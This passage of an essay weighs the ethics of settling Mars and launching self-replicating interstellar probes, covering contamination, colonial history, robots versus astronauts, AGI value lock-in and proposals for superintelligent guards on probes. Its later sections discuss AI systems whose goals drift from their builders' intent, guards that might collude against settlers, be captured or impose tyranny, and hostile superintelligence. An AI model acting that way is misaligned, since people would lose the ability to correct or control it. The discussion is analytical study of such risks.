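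Whether practical compromises work depends on how far contamination spreads. *A pragmatic approach to sovereignty on Mars* (2015) proposes letting settlers occupy limited plots and keeping large areas as planetary parks. Tavares and colleagues cite models in which winds carry contaminants from any landing site around the whole planet. If those models are right, parks would protect scenery much better than native life. Organisms that spread would not necessarily grow, however, and COSPAR considers most of the Martian surface hostile to all known organisms. People would therefore need to search the few promising places thoroughly for life before a crew landed anywhere.

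Some people think lifeless landscapes matter too. Tavares and colleagues suggest preserving places for their history, their beauty or their own sake, and warn that extensive mining would change how the Moon looks from Earth. Small mines would not change it, because the naked eye cannot make out the shape of anything on the Moon less than about 110 km across, although bright lights on its dark side could be visible at a much smaller size. The claim that a crater has value even if nobody ever sees it is harder to assess, because it provides no way to judge how much digging would be too much. People can make rules to protect particular places, such as the Apollo sites or a share of each type of terrain, without first deciding whether unseen craters have value.

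### Colonial history and needs on Earth

People disagree about whether it is offensive to call a settlement a "colony". Tavares and colleagues think the history behind the word is a practical warning. European expansion in the Americas brought wars, land seizures and diseases that cut the population by 90 percent. Private firms such as the East India Company governed people for profit. Colonisers also treated inhabited land as belonging to nobody, and Tavares and colleagues ask readers not to make the same assumption about Mars.

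Defenders of settlement such as Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, reply that Mars has no people to dispossess. This removes the worst wrong in the comparison with colonialism, but companies could still rule their workers, and settlement could still cause harm on Earth. As an example of such harm, Tavares and colleagues cite the telescope planned for Mauna Kea in Hawaii over the opposition of many Native Hawaiians. They weaken their legal case by calling the Outer Space Treaty non-binding, when it binds every state that has joined. Replacing "colony" with "settlement" is polite, but it would not help a worker who cannot get home. Consultation could change more, and a contributor to New Humanist's *How can we protect space so that it benefits all of humanity* has called on NASA to consult Indigenous communities about how people treat space environments.

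Other critics object to spending the money at all. The Prindle Post (2023) repeats a calculation that one Virgin Galactic ticket costs as much as a year's groceries for 53 average American families. But a passenger who stayed home might spend the money on another luxury, so the comparison supports taxing the rich at least as much as it supports stopping them from flying. The objection is stronger for public money, which a legislature could spend on something else. NASA receives less than half a percent of US federal spending, and that pays for weather and climate research as well as astronauts. A subsidy for a Mars city would have to compete for funding with vaccines and refuges on Earth, and it would be hard to defend if its main purpose were to save lives.

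### Sending people or machines

Machines could do much of the exploring without raising these questions about consent. In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), the astrophysicists Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue that robots explore at far lower cost than astronauts, risk no lives and improve every year, while human bodies stay just as fragile. Rees would leave human spaceflight to privately funded adventurers who accept high risks, and he calls mass emigration from Earth a dangerous delusion.

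The planetary scientist Ian Crawford replies in *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency* (2012) that people get far more done in the field than robots do. The two Apollo 17 astronauts who landed drove about 36 km in three days, a distance that took the Opportunity rover about nine years on Mars. Apollo crews also brought back nearly a hundred times as much rock and soil as all the robots sent to the Moon. People can also notice an odd rock and change the plan on the spot.

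Astronauts cost far more than rovers. Apollo cost about $257 billion in 2020 prices, or $43 billion per landing, and each landing cost as much as about 16 rovers like Perseverance. Opportunity was also slow partly because it was so far from Earth. In 1973, drivers on Earth steered the Soviet rover Lunokhod 2 about 39 km across the Moon in roughly four months. Goldsmith and Rees's argument is therefore stronger for the Moon and Crawford's for Mars, though Crawford's gets weaker as rovers make more decisions themselves. Astronauts orbiting Mars could drive rovers with almost no delay and leave no microbes on the ground.

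Whether people should settle is still an open question. Robots can find out what a place is like, so if the purpose is knowledge, they should usually go first and may be enough. But they cannot live there on anyone's behalf, so planners who want to create a new society have to defend that aim directly instead of relying on the science.

### Conditions for judging a plan

A regulator or a prospective settler could put these conditions to any plan. They are proposals, not law.

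| Condition | What people still dispute |
|---|---|
| Adults receive honest evidence of the risks and a funded way home | Whether an adult may give up the right to return |
| No planned births before animal studies in similar gravity; care for every pregnancy; no pressure either way | Whether a life worth living is enough, or parents owe a good one |
| No single person, company or program can cut off the air | How much duplication a small settlement can afford |
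| Workers can complain to an outside body and leave while in debt | How far a strike may interrupt life support |
| Robots search for life before crews land | Whether people should stay away if they find it |
| Some landscapes stay untouched, and affected communities are heard before launch | Whether lifeless places matter in themselves, and who may refuse |

A research base of 20 adults on three-year contracts could meet most of these conditions with enough money and spare ships. A self-sustaining city could not yet meet the condition on births, because nobody has done the necessary animal studies.

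## Setting rules for probes that cannot be recalled

If a base on Mars exploits its workers or spreads microbes, people on Earth can send inspectors, withhold supplies or bring the crew home. They could do none of this to a probe halfway to another star. A state's treaty duty of continuing supervision would still apply, but it would have little effect when each reply takes years to arrive. A self-replicating probe would be even harder to control, because a mistake in the first machine would pass to every copy. No such probe exists, and the rules for one are still only proposals.

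### From copying machines to other galaxies

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, describes the components it would need. A constructor builds whatever a tape of instructions describes. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller puts the new tape into the new machine. Living cells use DNA similarly. Copies would inherit any change to the tape, so one fault could reach all later copies. Von Neumann was interested in logic rather than spacecraft, and he assumed a ready supply of parts.

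*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, describes a self-replicating factory that would start from raw lunar soil. A "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes would build a second factory in a year. If every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand after ten years. The hardest problem was closure, meaning the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Early factories would probably have to import their electronics from Earth, which would slow them down but also let people on Earth stop them by withholding supplies.

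Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, extended the idea to other galaxies. Their plan has four steps:

1. Robots on Mercury start mining, powered by one square kilometre of solar panels.
2. They turn the metal into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mines. Because each batch speeds up the next, the whole planet is gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.
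3. Electromagnetic launchers fire probes directly at distant galaxies, without stops at the stars in between.
4. Each probe brakes with a rocket, lands on an asteroid or planet, and builds more collectors and more probes.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
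| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times hold only if the launchers take all the collectors' power, which Armstrong and Sandberg don't expect anyone to do. They want to show that a civilisation with a star's energy could launch the probes as a side project.

The six-hour figure depends heavily on the payload's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the self-copying part weighs 30 grams, including its AI, and note in support that an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes, as in a design Robert Freitas published in 1980, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of the collectors' power.

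### What nobody has demonstrated

No machine has yet built a complete copy of itself from raw rock. In 2008 a 3D printer called RepRap made the plastic parts for another RepRap, but people supplied the motors and electronics and put it together. Nobody has mined another planet or beamed power between worlds on an industrial scale. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 17 km per second, and a probe travelling at half the speed of light would be almost 9,000 times faster. Voyager 1 has worked for nearly 50 years, but the faster probe would still have to be working after about five million years, when it reached Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

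Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. A speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe travelling at 99 percent of light speed, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy to be confident that one arrived. The number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dust would raise it from about 31 probes per galaxy to hundreds of trillions.

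Other stars in our Galaxy are much easier targets than Andromeda, since the journeys are shorter and probes can go more slowly. The problem of control therefore arises even if nobody ever reaches Andromeda.

### Why launch may be the last point of control

Freitas's probe would take 500 years to copy itself. If the probe and all its copies kept copying themselves at that rate, there would be about a million probes after 10,000 years, ignoring travel time.

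Corrections sent to a fast-moving probe would arrive late. Suppose engineers find a dangerous fault 50 years after launch and send new instructions at the speed of light. The instructions would reach a probe moving at half the speed of light 100 years after launch. They would reach a probe moving at 80 percent of light speed 250 years after launch, and one moving at 99 percent 5,000 years after launch. If the probe has stopped at a nearby star, the message reaches it sooner, but the probe may already have sent copies elsewhere. Each copy must also accept the correction, but a probe designed to obey every order from Earth would also obey anyone who stole the command codes.

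Settlers who arrived first might be impossible to persuade or remove. They could defend themselves with a star's energy, while newcomers would have only what they could carry. Because punishment at such distances deters almost nobody, the first group could keep its values even if everyone else came to hate them.

Later missions could overtake a slow probe, as Jordan Stone (2025) points out in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, so a slow launch is less final. A probe at 1 percent of light speed takes 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri, so one at 10 percent could leave 380 years later and still get there first. Forethought therefore sees no threat from probes that travel very slowly or cannot copy themselves. The launch that matters is the first one that could win a race for territory or found a settlement able to cause a galaxy-wide disaster, but nobody knows how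 capable a probe would have to be to do either.

There may be a long time to prepare. When Stone wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first interstellar mission would launch in 2248, although rapid progress in AI could make it happen sooner. But launches get much harder to police as industry grows. Accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would take roughly three years of humanity's present energy use, which would be hard to hide, but the collectors they describe around the Sun would supply that energy in about 14 millionths of a second.

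### How AI could keep values in place

Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become nearly impossible to change. Rulers have rarely managed it for long, because they die and their successors want something else. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this source of change. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

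Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work. People write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. They store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. Newer AGIs do the daily work and learn from it, and the institution periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the newer ones still follow the constitution.

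Keeping the file intact is the easy part. Suppose the institution keeps five copies, each with a 1 percent chance of being lost in a century, and replaces lost copies every century. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion in any one century and about 0.01 percent over 100 million years.

The other assumptions are much less secure:

- The builders can give an AGI the goals they intend.
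- The AGI can learn without its goals changing, or the stored original can detect the change.
- No outsider ever becomes strong enough to overthrow the institution.

Nobody can yet guarantee that a highly capable AI will have the goals its builders intend. Today's neural networks do not store goals in a separate file that engineers could freeze while the rest of the system learns. A stored copy of the original AI might also fail to understand a successor with a million years more science. These problems do not rule out lock-in, because if the builders get the goals wrong and the other assumptions hold, the institution will preserve goals that nobody chose.

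Probes would make an overthrow less likely, since the first machine to reach an empty star system has no rivals there. They could also keep a civilisation unusually uniform, so that a single launch spreads one set of values, or one error, across the whole Galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star, which leaves few opportunities for values to drift between copies.

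### When more settlements mean more danger

A second settlement protects people from disasters that stay in one place. But if some disasters can spread through the whole Galaxy, every additional settlement is another place where one could start. Let N be the number of settled star systems and p the chance that any one of them starts such a disaster in a century. If the chances are independent, the total chance is

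1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 billion systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance of such an event per century, the chance of at least one per century is about 9.5 percent. The table uses the same illustrative p.

| Settled systems | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 billion | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |

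Jordan Stone concludes from this kind of reasoning that a disaster is practically certain eventually. That follows only if one is physically possible. If there were a 25 percent chance that physics allowed it, the risk in the first century would be 2.4 percent, and the total risk could never exceed 25 percent, however long people waited. The systems may also not be independent. If the same AI ran all of them, they would probably all start the disaster or all avoid it.

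Stone lists ten candidates and gives his own guesses about each. These are some of them.

| Candidate | How it would spread | Chance it is possible | Chance it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating weapons | Probes copy themselves and attack every settlement | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligence | It uses any of the other methods | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | A bubble of altered physics expands at light speed | 50% | 100% |
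| Strange matter | It converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Altered physical constants | Atoms or stars stop working | 10% | 100% |

There is no conceivable defence against vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hill. If something pushed one region out of that state, the change would spread outwards and destroy all matter, and no warning could arrive before it. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that natural cosmic rays have long collided at higher energies than particle accelerators reach, so present experiments are very unlikely to trigger it. No one knows whether a far more advanced civilisation could, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance. Stone estimates a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is physically possible, which doesn't mean that anyone could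 trigger it.

One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that most of the proposed threats either can be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. This is a good objection for weapons, because a settled star system could watch for them and shoot first. It is less reassuring for vacuum decay, where even a small probability matters.

Another comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at nearly light speed would put some people permanently out of danger, but speed alone wouldn't do this. A bubble that started 1,000 years after launch would catch a probe travelling at 99 percent of light speed about 100,000 years after launch. The expansion of the universe can permanently separate very distant galaxies, but this wouldn't protect anyone who stays in our galaxy.

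### A guard on every probe

In August 2026 Forethought expanded the *AI 2040* supplement's idea of putting a superintelligent guard on every probe. The guard would enforce a few universal rules, not just property rights. Its name, "nightwatchman", comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that does little more than protect people from force and fraud.

Forethought argues that if a star system can easily defend itself, its neighbours cannot stop it from torturing vast numbers of digital minds or building something that destroys the Galaxy. News of an invasion in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, and those who heard it might prefer to strengthen their own defences. Forethought concludes that prevention has to be local and already in place.

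Its universal code has three main rules: respect property, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. To enforce them, the guard would:

- stay stronger than everyone else in the settlement, and check any new superintelligence that people there build;
- audit how people use computers and other resources;
- stop any probe that tries to leave without its own copy of the guard, or that breaks limits on racing for territory;
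- accept new rules from legitimate authorities, such as a universal vote.

Otherwise settlers would govern themselves. The guard might also collect taxes and enforce contracts. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to fund a project for a partner in Andromeda, who promises to do the same in return. Without a guard in Andromeda, the person on Earth could keep paying for over two million years before learning that the partner had cheated.

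Forethought asks for "100% reliability", which it defines in a footnote as an expected number of failures well below one across all settlements and the whole future. That is an extreme standard. Keeping the total chance of a galaxy-wide disaster to 1 percent over a billion years would require each of 100 billion systems to have at most about a one in 100 billion billion chance of causing one per century. Suppose instead that one system in a million attempts something catastrophic each century and the guard stops all but one attempt in a million. The chance per system is then one in a trillion, which again gives a 9.5 percent chance of disaster per century.

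The guards must also leave with the first dangerous probe, because a rogue settlement might outrun or overpower guards sent later. Forethought would delay expansion until people had chosen the rules carefully, and perhaps until technology had nearly stopped advancing, so that the designers knew what the guards had to prevent.

### Tyranny, moral error, bad design and early defectors

A guard that can stop anyone from building a superweapon can also impose tyranny, because it can stop anyone from changing the government. It might have to monitor every large industrial site in every star system. Forethought accepts that no present government deserves such power, and says it would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the guard would enforce only the narrow code. Jordan Stone reaches similar requirements for any system that could prevent these disasters, and remarks that several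 of them "basically describe God". The channel for new rules may be the greatest danger, because whoever controls it controls every settlement it reaches.

Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had moved galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. This might spare most people who ever live from surveillance, but it would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering.

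Even the short code contains hard moral questions, and a wrong answer would be permanent if the probes could not be recalled. If people had written the code in 1800, its protection of property would have covered slaves. Preventing "astronomical suffering" requires a theory of which beings can suffer. *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes a side note on the question of what exactly counts as a negative experience. If the guards wrongly decided that digital minds felt nothing, they would permit the suffering they were there to stop, while treating ordinary disappointment as a serious harm might lead them to forbid most of life.

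The obvious remedy is to let people amend the code, but distance makes this slow. Sending a proposal from Earth to the far side of the Galaxy and receiving a vote back would take up to 150,000 years. Letting each region amend its own code would be faster, but a region could then vote to permit the dangerous experiment.

A superintelligence's design may be impossible to verify. Engineers can prove that some software does what its specification says, but the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. A superintelligence would be far larger, and nobody has written a precise specification of astronomical suffering to check it against. Forethought expects provably secure AI to become possible eventually. If it doesn't, the plan will not meet Forethought's own standard.

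Using several guard designs would make some failures less likely and others more likely. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If every probe carries the same design, all the guards have a 1 percent chance of failing together. With ten independent designs spread among the probes, a failure everywhere becomes almost impossible, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 9.6 percent, and one flawed design is enough to allow a galaxy-wide disaster. Giving each probe three different guards, any of which could block an action, would avoid this trade-off, provided their flaws were independent and the guards did not cooperate against the settlers. It would also triple the opportunities for a false alarm.

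**Defection before agreement.** The plan must cover every probe, so a single group that launches first can defeat it. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a persecuted or criminal group might flee too fast for anyone ever to catch it. They add that fear could start a race. Several powers might each be content to leave the universe empty but launch anyway because they expect the others to. A dominant power might try to prevent escapes by sending "police probes" everywhere first, but it would then be seizing the universe itself.

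An agreement on who owns which star systems would reduce the reward for leaving early, but it wouldn't stop people who wanted to escape all authority. The only reliable way to stop them is to inspect the launchers. Inspection has to begin while launchers are large and rare, which means long before anyone can build the guards.

### What waiting costs

Distant galaxies are moving away from us ever faster, so each year some pass beyond the reach of anything people could launch. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year.

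| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |

This is nearly one bright galaxy a year, by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of reachable galaxies. Stars also burn fuel while people wait. The Sun uses roughly a ten-billionth of its lifetime supply each year, so counting fuel would raise the loss from waiting by about half.

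These losses are huge in absolute terms but tiny as a share of what remains. Suppose expansion today would have a 50 percent chance of going well, and a century of reflection would raise this to 51 percent. The expected value of the future would rise by 2 percent, and losing that much to receding galaxies would take 100 million years of delay. A century of waiting would be worth the lost galaxies if it raised the chance of expansion going well by as little as one in 100 million.

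The risk of extinction during the wait matters much more than the loss of galaxies. Ord puts the total risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, which is 5,000 times the fraction of galaxies lost each year. If a century's delay added a 2 percent risk of extinction that expansion would have removed, that risk would cancel the whole benefit in the example. This is a stronger argument for protecting people in the meantime than for launching probes early, since the probes would arrive too late to help with the main risks of the next century.

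The benefit of waiting also depends on people using the time to argue, test designs and change their minds. A century in which one government silenced its critics could lower the chance of a good outcome.

### Delay, a charter or no rules

| | Delay | Minimal charter that people can amend | Unregulated expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must agree on | No fast or self-replicating probe leaves yet | A few prohibitions, and who may change them | Nothing |
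| What someone must verify | Launchers and factories in the solar system | That every guard obeys the charter | Nothing |
| Worst failure | One group launches anyway, or the ban never ends | The wrong rules, or a captured guard, everywhere | A disaster or mass suffering that nobody can stop |

There is a reasonable case for unregulated expansion. If no disaster can spread across the Galaxy, billions of independent settlements would be extremely hard to destroy, and no ruler or faulty guard could control them all. They could also try many ways of living. But this case depends on unsettled physics, and unregulated expansion would not help the victims of a cruel settlement. It is also the hardest choice to reverse, because people could not recall the probes after launch. If they delayed, they could still allow free expansion later.

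A charter would have to be very short to limit the damage from moral error. It might cover only the release of self-replicating machines and experiments that could destroy other systems, and leave property and taxes to the settlers. If two or three generations of probes can reach nearly every star, a limit of three generations would restrain almost nothing. Copying would have to stop after the first generation, or not begin at all. Nobody could safely put even this short charter into effect today, because engineers cannot yet verify the guard it would need.

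Delay is the best of the three options for now because it requires the least knowledge. It does not depend on a theory of suffering or a trustworthy superintelligence. A ban on launches could still allow slow scientific probes that cannot copy themselves. An expiry date, like the one MacAskill wants for major new laws, would make it harder for one power to make the ban permanent.

People could use the delay for experiments as well as debate. A reader replying to Forethought suggests increasing each person's resources tenfold at a time within the solar system, and studying what goes wrong before the next increase. People could test the guards gradually too, starting with one in a single habitat near Earth. This guard would have authority over only one kind of machine, and the residents would control its switch. People could then try to deceive it and see whether it stays within its limits.

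Nobody can build a self-replicating probe yet, so a ban on launching them would disrupt little today. Inspectors could learn to enforce the ban while a launcher is still too big to hide.
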